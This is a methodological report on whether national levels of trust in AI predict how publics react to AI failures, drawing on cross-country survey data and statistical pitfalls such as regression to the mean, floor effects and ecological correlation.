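# Does Trust in AI Predict How a Country Reacts When AI Fails?

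## The question and how it can be tested

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) varies widely between countries, and polling companies have measured the differences for several years. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers 30 countries, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia are among the most excited about AI products. Commentators often use such figures to predict how a country would react to a serious AI failure, expecting trusting publics to forgive it and wary ones to turn against the technology.

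Trust in AI may not predict how a country reacts when AI fails. Suppose 80% of adults trust AI in one country and 30% in another, and people in both learn on the same day that a medical chatbot's bad advice has killed several patients. People in the first country might put the deaths down to bad luck, or they might feel betrayed because they had believed the chatbot was safe. In the second country, the news would confirm what most people already thought, but they expected little of AI and have little trust left to lose. Either country could plausibly react more strongly, so the question has to be tested with evidence.

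In this report, a safety failure is a publicly known event in which a technology, or the people in charge of it, causes or nearly causes serious harm. Baseline trust is a country's level of trust before the failure.

### Trust in what, and what counts as a reaction

A person who "trusts AI" may trust the technology, meaning that she relies on AI systems or believes they are safe and fair. She may also trust the companies that build and sell them, the public bodies that are supposed to regulate them competently and in the public interest, or other people, including strangers who will use AI in their dealings with her. Pollsters ask about these separately. Ipsos found that 54% of people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trust companies that use AI to keep their data safe. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has one survey item on trust in AI itself and another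 on trust in the companies that use it. Pew Research Center also distinguished between regulators, asking people whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively.

The distinction matters because a failure rarely damages all four equally. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, people may conclude that the software is unsafe, that the company cut corners, or that the ministry should never have licensed the car. In the first two cases, people who trust regulators could react more mildly because they expect someone competent to fix the problem. In the third, the failure damages trust in the regulators themselves. A prediction that high-trust countries will react mildly therefore needs to specify what people in those countries trust.

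People can also react in different ways, by changing their attitudes, their behaviour (they stop using a product, or refuse it) or their political demands, and one can change without the others. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier research which found that opposition to nuclear power strengthened in Europe after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, but that only a minority of people reported changing what they ate. Something similar could happen with AI. In *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), two thirds of the people surveyed said they intentionally use AI regularly. Many of them would find it hard to stop, so their continued use after a scandal would be weak evidence that they had forgiven it.

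### Three predictions

The cushioning hypothesis is that high baseline trust softens the reaction to a failure, because people interpret the failure charitably. In political science, the idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when David Easton argued that citizens hold a "reservoir of goodwill" towards their political system, which keeps annoyance with a particular government from turning into rejection of the whole system. If the same is true of AI, a trusting public will treat the chatbot deaths as a freak accident or the fault of one careless firm.

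Easton's reservoir has found only weak support in politics, the field it was proposed for. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, used a panel survey that followed the same Germans over up to 29 waves between 2016 and 2024. If the reservoir worked, people with a history of satisfaction should have kept more of their deeper attachment to democracy when their opinion of the government fell. Past satisfaction made only a modest difference, and only for a few outcomes. The study covers only one country and concerns trust in a political system, so it cannot rule out a cushion for AI, but it does mean that we should not assume one exists.

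Under the disappointment hypothesis, high baseline trust instead makes the reaction harsher, because the failure breaks expectations. Brockner, Tyler and Cooperschneider (1992), in *The Influence of Prior Commitment to an Institution on Reactions*, studied employees who had kept their jobs through a round of layoffs, and citizens who had recently dealt with legal authorities. In both settings, the most negative reactions came from people who had felt highly committed beforehand and who thought the institution had treated them unfairly. The perceived unfairness is as important as the prior commitment. A trusting public might stay calm after a failure that looks like bad luck but react most strongly to one that looks like deceit or negligence, in which case the cushioning and disappointment hypotheses would each hold for different failures. How firmly people hold their trust may matter as well.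 In experiments on company crises summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, the certainty of people's earlier good opinion determined whether it protected the company or made the reaction worse. About half of the respondents surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues say they don't feel they understand AI, which suggests that much of the measured trust in it is loosely held.

Baseline trust may also have no relation to the reaction once exposure and politics are accounted for. Exposure means how directly the failure affects a country's public, including how many people use the system that failed, whether the victims were compatriots, and whether the government is about to install something similar. Politics means whether a party, a pressure group or a newspaper has reasons to keep the story in the news. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen,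 2017) offers a model of this approach. It tests whether distance from the accident, reliance on nuclear power, press freedom and the building of new reactors explain why support for nuclear power fell further in some countries than in others. A similar study of AI would first account for exposure and politics, then check whether baseline trust explained any of the remaining differences between countries.

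### The test as an equation

All three predictions fit into one line, with one observation for each country *c*:

change in country *c* = *a* + *b* × baseline trust + *g* × exposure + error

The change is trust after the failure minus trust before it, in percentage points, so a fall is a negative number. The constant *a* sets the general level of the reaction. The coefficient *g* is the extra change for each unit of exposure. The error term covers everything else, including politics, unless the analyst can measure politics and add a separate term for it. The main coefficient of interest, *b*, is the difference in reaction between two equally exposed countries whose baseline trust differs by one point.

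Take the 80% and the 30% country again, assume equal exposure, and let their trust fall by 10 points on average. Invented slopes of 0.2 in either direction would then look like this:

| Prediction | *b* | Country at 80% | Country at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cushioning | +0.2 | falls by 5 points | falls by 15 points |
| Disappointment | −0.2 | falls by 15 points | falls by 5 points |
| No relation | 0 | falls by 10 points | falls by 10 points |

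If the outcome is one that rises when people are upset, such as the share who want a ban, the signs reverse, so cushioning would give a negative *b*.

Leaving out exposure can produce a slope even when trust has no effect. Suppose the true *b* is zero, but each extra point of trust goes with half a point more AI use, and each extra point of use deepens the fall by 0.2 points. An analyst who ignores use will find a slope of 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1 and may mistake it for disappointment. Exposure could have had a similar effect after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, because China and South Korea, which had high earlier support for nuclear power and large falls afterward, are both close to Japan.

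A regression meant only to forecast a country's reaction can leave out exposure to AI, because trust can predict a strong reaction even if heavy AI use causes it. Testing whether trust itself affects the reaction requires including exposure. But people may use AI because they trust it, in which case holding use constant removes part of trust's effect.

The baseline must also be measured before the failure. Latré and colleagues had to use a poll from the weeks after Fukushima, in which people recalled their earlier opinion after answering questions about the accident. The researchers thought this probably exaggerated the change. Relying on recall would also bias *b*, because people who overstate their former support raise both the baseline and the apparent fall.

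### Negative slopes that mean nothing

Even a baseline from the right date contains some error. If a poll happens to put a country too high, the next poll will probably put it lower, even if nobody there has changed their mind. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more average one. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013), a tutorial for medical researchers, gives an example from trials of blood-pressure drugs. Many trials seemed to show that the drugs worked best in patients who started with the highest pressure, but the pattern disappeared with a sounder analysis.

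Suppose that true levels of trust have a standard deviation of 13 points across countries and that each poll has an error of 3 points. That error is plausible because a random sample of 500 people already has a sampling error of about 2 points, and question wording and weighting add more. The variances are 169 and 9, which sum to 178. Reliability, the share of the measured variance that is real, is 169/178, or about 0.95. The remaining share, *k*, is about 0.05. If no country truly changes, the slope of measured change on measured baseline will be −*k*, or about −0.05. The measured 50-point gap between the two example countries would then shrink by about 2.5 points because of polling error alone.

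This bias is small and easy to correct. The statistician Nils Blomqvist proposed correcting the slope to (*b* + *k*)/(1 − *k*). Chiolero and colleagues tested his method on a thousand simulated groups of 500 children, using their body mass index at ages 5 and 10. It recovered the true relation on average, provided they knew the size of the measurement error. The correction turns −0.05 into zero. Without it, a true cushioning slope of +0.2 would appear in the polls as about +0.14.

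Real drift is a bigger worry, because trust in a country goes up and down for reasons unrelated to any failure, such as an election or a popular new product. When the spread between countries stays the same, the slope of change on baseline equals the correlation between the two polls, minus one. A correlation of 0.95 gives a harmless slope of −0.05, but a correlation of 0.8 gives −0.2, so drift alone can produce the disappointment slope in the table. If the two measurements are unrelated, the slope is −1 and the correlation between baseline and change is −0.71. Blomqvist's correction will not remove this drift if *k* covers only polling error. The obvious safeguard is to estimate the slope over a quiet period of the same length and compare it with the slope over the period that includes the failure.

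Floor effects are another problem, because a country where 30% of people trust AI cannot fall by more than 30 points. Suppose a failure turns one in four trusting people against AI in every country. A country at 80% drops 20 points, while a country at 30% drops 7.5. The slope is −0.25, even though people who trusted AI were equally likely to change sides in both places. The first country reacted more in points but not in the share of trusting people lost, so a careful study would report both. Political demands have the same problem at the top of the scale. If 90% of a wary public already wants strict rules, a scandal can add at most 10 points, so a trusting public with more room to move will look more agitated. Dropping respondents who gave the same extreme answer before and after is a partial check. Latré and colleagues did this, and their results held.

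Polling error, drift back to the average and the floor all push *b* in the negative direction, towards disappointment. A positive slope would appear despite these effects, so it deserves more attention than a negative slope of the same size.

### Thirty countries are few

International AI surveys cover a few dozen countries at most, and each country counts as one observation in this test, no matter how many people pollsters interviewed there. With 30 countries, a correlation between baseline and change must exceed about 0.36 in either direction to differ significantly from zero at the conventional 5% level, and with 11 countries the threshold rises to about 0.60.

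A correlation that misses the threshold for statistical significance is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 30 countries would detect it only a little more than a third of the time. Raising that to four times in five would take about 85 countries, more than most surveys cover. Neighbouring countries also share languages, news and allies, so 30 countries provide less information than 30 independent cases would, and each control variable reduces it further.

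Research on nuclear power illustrates the difficulty. Bauer and colleagues found that countries with higher long-term acceptance of nuclear power tended to react more negatively to Fukushima, which fits the disappointment pattern, but the correlation (−0.29 across 31 countries) was not statistically significant. A steeper rise in acceptance in the years before the accident went with a slightly milder reaction across the 31 countries, but with a much harsher one in a smaller group of 23. A researcher with only one of these samples could have argued in good faith for either cushioning or disappointment, depending on the sample.

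### Countries are not persons

Studying individuals can't make up for the shortage of countries, because a relation that holds between people need not hold between countries, or the reverse. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, by the sociologist W. S. Robinson, is the classic demonstration. In the 1930 American census, about 10% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was positive, at 0.118. Across states it was −0.526, meaning that states with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled where the schools were good and most natives could read.

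The same could be true of trust in AI. Within every country, the people who trust AI most might be the quickest to excuse a failure, yet trust might still fall most in the countries where it was highest, perhaps because newspapers there had promised more or because governments had put AI into more public services. An experiment on individuals can show that trust can soften a person's reaction to a failure, but not whether one country will react more calmly than another.

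### Choosing the failures

A before-and-after comparison needs a moment that separates before from after. Political scientists call events that supply one "focusing events", a term John Kingdon coined in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that the standard definition requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare, to cause harm or reveal possible harm to a particular place or group, and to become known to policymakers and the public at practically the same time. An oil spill meets this definition, but *During Disaster* argues that a pandemic does not, because it builds up over weeks or months and nobody can name the day on which people discovered it. Harm from software often builds up gradually too, and the analyst then has to decide which poll to use as the baseline.

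Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed the dominant issues in their policy field, and that interest groups often worked to expand or contain an issue afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues stress that such events are only *potentially* focusing, since no one can know beforehand how much attention one will draw. The effect on law also varies. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings draw intense attention but often change no law. A researcher who collects only the AI failures that caused an outcry therefore selects cases by their result and misses those where the public reacted little. It is better to select failures by what was known on the day, such as how sudden the failure was and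 how much harm it did.

Where a failure happens matters as much as what kind of failure it is. Bauer and colleagues treat responses to accidents at home and abroad as separate problems, and both they and Latré and colleagues left Japan out of their analyses of Fukushima. People at home may face the danger themselves, and the companies and regulators at fault are their own. People abroad mostly hear about the event in the news and interpret it through ideas about the technology that they have held for years. They can also decide that it doesn't concern them. Bauer and colleagues note that people in Finland kept a clear distinction between Japanese and Finnish reactors.

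Estimating the slope *b* requires reactions from many countries to the same event. A failure abroad can provide reactions from dozens of countries, but only from people who watched it from a distance. Governments and companies worry about how people react to a failure at home, but each such failure provides data from only one country. Estimating *b* from domestic failures therefore requires pooling different accidents in different places, so the estimate also reflects the differences between those accidents.

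## How much people in different countries trust AI

People in China, India and much of Southeast Asia tend to say they trust AI, while North Americans and many Europeans tend to say they don't. Across 47 countries, Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Gaps between individual countries can be much wider. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, 73% of people in China and 27% in Canada trusted companies that use AI to protect their personal data. Stanford HAI compared several large surveys and found that Southeast Asians were consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

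A country's ranking on trust in AI depends heavily on what pollsters ask and whom they reach. Germans rank low on trust in AI but high on trust in their country to regulate it, so a forecaster could cite a good survey to call them either wary or trusting.

### The main surveys

Ipsos and Gillespie's team in Melbourne work mainly with online panels, while Pew Research Center also reaches people who are offline. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's 2025 results from 25 countries. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States and two separate American samples of 3,605 and 5,023. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 37 countries the following year. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes a Gallup survey that also covers 37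 countries.

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is an academic survey in which research institutes around the world ask national samples the same questions. Its 2024 round was the first on digital life. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analyse three of the questions in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*.

| Survey | Sample and dates | Main questions used here |
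|---|---|---|
| Ipsos 2026 | 23,532 adults in 32 countries, mostly online | Do you agree that companies using AI will protect your personal data? |
| Melbourne/KPMG | 48,340 people in 47 countries, online, November 2024 to January 2025 | Do you trust AI systems? |
| Pew 2025 | 25 countries, January to June 2025, by phone, face to face or online | Does the growing use of AI make you more excited, more concerned, or both equally? How far do you trust your country to regulate AI effectively? |
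| Pew 2026 | More than 50,000 people in 37 countries, February to June 2026 | Are you more excited or more concerned? Will AI lead to fewer jobs? |
| Gallup 2026 | 37 countries | Are your feelings about AI positive or negative? Will it improve your daily life? |
| ISSP | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries, late 2022 to early 2026, by various methods | How worried are you that AI will take over many jobs? How comfortable would you be in a driverless car, or having a robot operate on you? |

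Of these questions, only Melbourne/KPMG's is about trust in AI itself. The others are about companies, regulators, feelings or particular uses, although commentators often report the answers to all of them as trust in AI.

### Rankings change with the question

In surveys, Nigerians report more trust in AI than Germans do, but less trust in their own country to regulate it. A chart in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* shows trust in AI highest in India and Nigeria and comparatively low in Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Pew found that 70% of Germans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 46% of Nigerians.

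Canadians also trust their country more than they trust AI companies. In Pew's 2025 survey, 45% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34% across the 25 countries surveyed. Yet 64% trusted Canada to regulate AI, compared with a median of 55%. If an AI company caused a disaster, Canadians would have little trust in the company to lose, but they could lose a good deal of trust in its regulator.

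Japan is even harder to place on a single scale. ISSP respondents there were consistently more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery, and only 28% of Japanese adults told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. But only 41% trusted Japan to regulate it. Awareness was high, with 53% having heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of any country in the survey. If trust softens the reaction to a failure, Japan's comfort with AI suggests a mild reaction, while its low trust in regulators suggests a harsh one.

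Regional averages can mislead too. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three ISSP questions, despite Southeast Asia's reputation for optimism. About 82% of Filipinos worried that AI would take over many jobs, compared with an average of about 60% across the 29 countries.

Small changes in a question's wording can affect the results, even within one country. In 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. That 13-point difference equals the gap between the United States and the United Kingdom on Pew's question. "Effectively" is mostly about competence, while "responsibly" is also about motives. People can also trust their country, including its courts and state legislatures, more than its current leaders. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use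 AI chatbots* (2026) reports a later Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI, compared with 47% who distrusted the United States to do so in Pew's 2025 survey. Some people may have changed their minds between the surveys, but Americans seem to express less trust when the question mentions the government.

Survey results on excitement differ even more. In a Google survey, 69% of Mexicans and 33% of Americans were excited about AI, a gap of 36 points. In Pew's 2025 survey, 13% of Mexicans and 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned, a gap of 3 points. Pew let people answer that they were equally excited and concerned, and 47% of Mexicans did. Counting all of them as excited would raise Pew's figure for Mexico to only 60%, so the extra option can't explain the whole difference. The two surveys probably also sampled different kinds of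 people at different times.

In September 2026, Gallup and Pew published their 37-country surveys within a week of each other, with nearly opposite headlines. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of its 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew found that a median of 37% were more worried than excited and 41% felt both equally (The News International, 2026, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*). Both results can be true, because someone who is both excited and worried can still call her feelings positive overall.

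Gallup also asked adults who were aware of AI whether it would improve their daily lives, and majorities said yes in 25 countries. People who have never heard of AI can hardly have a view of it, but leaving them out removes many more people in Kenya than in Canada, so the remaining samples are not equally representative of their countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe this dilemma for pollsters, noting that a question that is easy and relevant in one country may confuse people in another.

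Including everyone creates a different problem. Only 46% of Indian adults told Pew in 2025 that they had heard at least a little about AI, but 89% trusted India to regulate it effectively. So at least 43% trusted their country to regulate something they did not report having heard of. They were presumably expressing confidence in India or its government, so their answers are very weak evidence of how they view AI. India's low level of concern about AI (19%) also needs careful interpretation, because about a quarter of Indians gave no answer to that question, compared with only about 2% of Americans.

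### Who answers, and how frankly

Online samples match the population well in countries where nearly everyone is online. In many poorer countries, people who join online panels are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population, as Ipsos warns. Suppose half of a country's adults are online and 80% of them trust AI, while only 50% of the others do. Then 65% of all adults trust AI, but an online poll would give 80%.

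Pew's results suggest that online polls usually exaggerate enthusiasm for AI. In many countries, adults who are online almost constantly and adults with more education are less likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, 20% of near-constant internet users were more concerned than excited, compared with 52% of people who go online less often. Online polls probably exaggerate enthusiasm most in poorer countries, which widens the measured gap between emerging and advanced economies.

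The gap between richer and poorer countries was small in Pew's 2025 survey, which included people who are rarely or never online. The median share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. The median share who trusted their own country to regulate AI was 55% and 54%, respectively. Pew asked different questions from Gillespie and colleagues, so sampling may not explain the 18-point gap that Gillespie and colleagues found. Lippert also reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries in 2026. Still, the evidence that poorer countries trust AI much more than rich ones comes largely from people with good internet connections.

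Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries but in only one high-income country, Israel. It surveyed people in the other high-income countries by phone or through panels. People may answer an interviewer in their home differently than they would by phone or online, and with this design researchers cannot separate that effect from the effect of income.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In an experiment in Kazakhstan published in 1999, the political scientist Debra Javeline gave people opposite versions of the same statements. Ethnic Kazakhs were more likely than ethnic Russians to agree with either version. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements about AI, so acquiescence could distort its comparisons between countries. If half the people in each of two countries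 trust AI, but 10% of people in one country agree with every statement, that country will score 55% and the other 50%.

One way to check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is to see whether people agree with both hopeful and fearful statements about AI. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 68% of people were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. That could be acquiescence, but mixed feelings are also a sensible response to AI. Questions that don't ask for agreement provide better evidence. Pew asked how much people trusted their country to regulate AI, and trust was still very high in Indonesia (74%) and India. Acquiescence may inflate the figures for some Asian countries, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

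China's figures deserve the most caution. Neither Pew's 2025 survey nor the ISSP data that Bautista and colleagues used includes mainland China, so the evidence for its high trust comes mostly from online panels. Respondents may also hide critical views for fear of the authorities. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested whether people hide such views by using list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of the sample sees one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share who agree with it. Support for the Chinese Communist Party was above 90% when the researchers asked directly but only 50% to 70% in the list experiments.

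Saying whether you trust a company to protect your data is much less dangerous than saying whether you support the party. Even if guarded answers inflated the Ipsos figure by 40 points, the largest gap in those experiments, 33% of people in China would still trust companies with their data, slightly more than in Canada. People in China probably trust AI companies more than Canadians do, though the difference may be much smaller than the 46 points Ipsos measured.

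### Most of the variation is within countries

Bautista and colleagues estimated that only about 5% to 7% of the variation in responses to the three ISSP questions about AI was between countries. The rest was between people living in the same country.

The measure they used is the intraclass correlation. They sorted people into two groups on each question, for instance worried or not worried about jobs, and fitted a model in which the odds of being worried vary from country to country. The usual formula for such a model is

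share between countries = *v* / (*v* + 3.29)

where *v* is the variance between countries on the model's log-odds scale, and 3.29 is the fixed variance that the model assigns to differences between individuals. A share of 5% gives a *v* of about 0.17, or a standard deviation of about 0.42.

Even at 5% to 7%, there is room for large differences between national averages, so the small figure doesn't show that nationality is unimportant. If 60% of people are worried in a typical country, about 69% would be worried in a country one standard deviation above it and about 50% in a country one standard deviation below. Two standard deviations away, the figures are about 77% and 40%. The actual extremes on the jobs question were similar, at roughly 82% in the Philippines and 43% in Finland. Many countries are close together in the middle, though, and Bautista and colleagues warn against ranking them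 by small differences. Comparisons are also uncertain because some institutes collected their data in late 2022, when ChatGPT was new, and others more than three years later.

Trust may vary somewhat more by country than the worry and comfort that the ISSP questions measure. In a simpler calculation from Pew's 2025 percentages, which gives each country equal weight, differences between countries account for 8% to 9% of the variation in people's trust in their own country to regulate AI. They account for about 4% of the variation in whether people are mainly concerned about AI.

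It is therefore risky to treat a country as having a single level of trust. In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is larger than the gap between the most concerned country in Pew's survey, the United States (50%), and the least concerned, South Korea (16%). After an AI failure, older and younger Greeks might react quite differently, and the national average could describe neither group. An angry minority may also matter more than the average if it organises, protests or controls a party that the government needs.

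National averages still matter for some purposes, because governments and companies deal with whole publics. Politicians face different pressures in a country where 80% of people are worried than in one where 45% are. The ISSP figures also describe opinions in ordinary times. After a failure, people in the same country watch the same news and hear the same politicians, so reactions could differ more between countries than attitudes do beforehand.

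### Why countries differ

Income is the most common explanation for these differences, and it fits Gillespie and colleagues' figures. It also fits a 2026 poll (GZERO Media, 2026) in which people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society. But there are many exceptions. South Korea, Israel and Japan are rich but had low levels of concern in Pew's 2025 survey. Brazil is much poorer than the United States, but nearly as large a share of its people (48%) were mainly concerned.

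Income is also hard to separate from awareness. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of its adults who had heard a lot about AI. Pew's figures only weakly support the idea that people in richer countries worry more because they have heard more about what could go wrong. Across the 25 countries, the correlation between having heard a lot and being mainly concerned is about 0.36, just short of statistical significance. Within many countries, the relation is reversed, as it was with Robinson's immigrants. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Telling the public more about AI might therefore not make people more worried, even though people in better-informed countries tend to worry more.

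Expected economic gains and losses are a more direct explanation. People may welcome AI where they expect it to bring growth and resent it where they expect it to take office jobs. Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries are more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries. The News International reports that Pew's Moira Fagan links this to awareness, because people who have heard more about AI are more likely to believe it will eliminate jobs.

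But people can expect job losses without being against AI. Roughly seven in ten South Koreans or more expected AI to cost jobs in Pew's 2026 survey, although South Korea had been the country least concerned about AI the year before. Similarly, young adults in Canada, France, Indonesia and several other countries feared for jobs more than older people did, yet in 2025 the young had been less concerned about AI overall in most of the countries Pew surveyed. The ISSP results also don't divide simply between rich and poor countries. Finland and Lithuania, both high-income, were among the least worried about jobs, while the Philippines was the most worried. Its large call-centre industry may be part of the reason, but the ISSP did not test that.

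Using AI might also build trust in it, but surveys disagree about this. In Stanford HAI's chart, countries with high trust in AI also tend to have many workers who use it intentionally. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup found wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". The results may differ because the chart counts use among workers, while Gallup reports on adults in general. Workers who use AI in Nigeria may be a small and unusually enthusiastic group, whereas daily users in the United States include many people who have little choice. Where trust and use do go together, either could be causing the other.

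Trust in institutions is the best-supported explanation, at least for trust in regulators. In most of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican did, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. Trust in other regulators follows the same pattern. Among Poles with a favourable opinion of the European Union, 61% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable opinion. Few of these people can have compared AI laws in detail, so they are probably relying on their general opinion of the institution.

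It is less clear whether institutional trust also makes people less worried about AI. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who are excited about AI are more likely to trust their country to regulate it, and in Greece the gap between excited and concerned people is 35 points. Confidence in regulators might calm people's fears, or enthusiasm for AI might make regulation look easy. Some people may also be more trusting in general.

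In Pew's 2025 data, countries where more people trust their own country to regulate AI tend to have fewer people who are mainly concerned about it (a correlation of about −0.51). But much of that correlation comes from India, with very high trust and low concern, and Greece, with very low trust and high concern. Without them, it falls to about −0.35 and is no longer statistically significant, so the comparison is inconclusive. Australia, for example, has both high trust and widespread concern, with 65% trusting their country to regulate AI and 49% mainly concerned about it.

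## Whether the differences between countries last

Anyone who predicts a country's reaction from its trust in AI will probably be using a poll that is a year or more old when the failure happens. An old poll is useful for this only if countries' rankings stay roughly the same, and so far they mostly have. The countries that were most positive about AI in 2021 were generally still the most positive in 2026, even though people nearly everywhere had become more nervous about it.

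Trust in AI can only predict differences between countries if their ranking by trust lasts. A change in the world average matters much less, because it affects all the countries being compared. If trust fell by 10 points in every country, the average would also fall by 10, but the ranking would stay the same and the correlation between the old and new figures would be exactly 1. The average could also stay the same while trust rose in half the countries and fell in the other half, which could change the ranking.

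### Countries have mostly kept their places

The longest-running evidence comes from Ipsos, which asks people in each wave of its survey whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Across the 29 countries with figures for both 2023 and 2026, the correlation between levels of agreement in the two years is about 0.95, so countries mostly kept their positions relative to one another. Great Britain, Brazil and Sweden moved most. In Britain, agreement fell from 46% to 38%, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

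A comparison that starts earlier is a harder test because it spans the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives results by country from November and December 2021, and Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) from May and June 2023. Both surveys include the same 25 countries. The table shows ten of them, with averages and correlations for all 25.

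| % who agree, late 2021 → mid-2023 | AI has more benefits than drawbacks | I trust companies that use AI as much as other companies | AI makes me nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 71 → 65 | 68 → 67 | 53 → 58 |
| Mexico | 65 → 73 | 60 → 66 | 38 → 48 |
| South Korea | 62 → 66 | 46 → 55 | 32 → 44 |
| Brazil | 57 → 64 | 50 → 60 | 35 → 51 |
| Italy | 50 → 55 | 48 → 53 | 26 → 50 |
| Japan | 42 → 52 | 39 → 44 | 20 → 23 |
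| Sweden | 40 → 39 | 39 → 42 | 37 → 53 |
| Great Britain | 38 → 46 | 35 → 45 | 50 → 65 |
| United States | 35 → 37 | 35 → 36 | 52 → 63 |
| France | 31 → 37 | 34 → 37 | 32 → 52 |
| *Average of 25 countries* | 50 → 53 | 48 → 51 | 40 → 51 |
| *Correlation between the waves* | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

On the first question, the ten most positive countries were the same in 2021 and 2023, as were the nine least positive, all of them rich Western countries. Rankings within those groups did change. India dropped from first to joint sixth, though this may be partly because Ipsos changed how it interviewed people there. It surveyed every country entirely online in 2021 and every country except India entirely online in 2023.

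The question in the second column actually asks about trust, and its results were nearly as stable as those in the first. Each wave included about 700 people per country on average, so chance alone would make two polls of the same country differ by 2 or 3 points. That could account for over a third of the variance in how much trust changed in each country.

Ipsos has asked whether companies using AI will protect personal data only since 2023. The average fell from 50% that year to 47% in 2026. Canada fell from 34% to 27% and Britain from 42% to 37%. Both were already below average and fell a little further behind. That fits a stable ranking, but two countries are far too few to establish one.

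The correlations also suggest that many of the changes between waves were temporary. If countries had drifted steadily from their old positions, the correlation would weaken as the interval grew. Multiplying the correlations for 2021 to 2023 (0.94) and 2023 to 2026 (0.95) gives an expected correlation of roughly 0.89 for the whole period, but the actual figure is about 0.97, across 26 countries. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the sets of countries differ slightly, and China, which is near the top of the ranking, is missing from the 2023 wave. Britain's 8-point fall after 2023 is an example of a temporary change being reversed, since it returned the country to 38%, its 2021 level. An analyst who needs a baseline would therefore do better to average several waves than to use the latest one.

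Some of the lasting changes narrowed the gap between countries. Stanford HAI reports that between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and by 10 in France, though it was still only about 41% in France.

### The jump in nervousness after ChatGPT

The world average has moved sharply only once, and mainly on one question. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) concludes that attitudes haven't shifted much since a sudden movement between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which it attributes to the introduction of ChatGPT. The averages bear this out. (Ipsos conducted what it counts as the 2022 wave in late 2021.)

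| Average across countries, % who agree | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes me nervous | 39 | 52 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| AI makes me excited | – | 54 | 53 | 53 | 51 |
| Companies using AI will protect my data | – | 50 | 47 | 48 | 47 |

The set of countries changes from wave to wave, which exaggerates the jump a little. Russia and China, where few people were nervous, dropped out after the 2022 wave, and New Zealand and Ireland, where most people were, joined in 2023. In the 25 countries that took part in both waves, nervousness rose by about 11 points, compared with 13 when all countries are included. It rose in every one of the 25, by as little as 1 point in South Africa and as much as 24 in Italy.

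Changes in the set of countries are one reason to be wary of small movements in the world average. Another is that the reported average can differ from the average of the country figures. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but Ipsos' own country figures for 2025 average about 56%.

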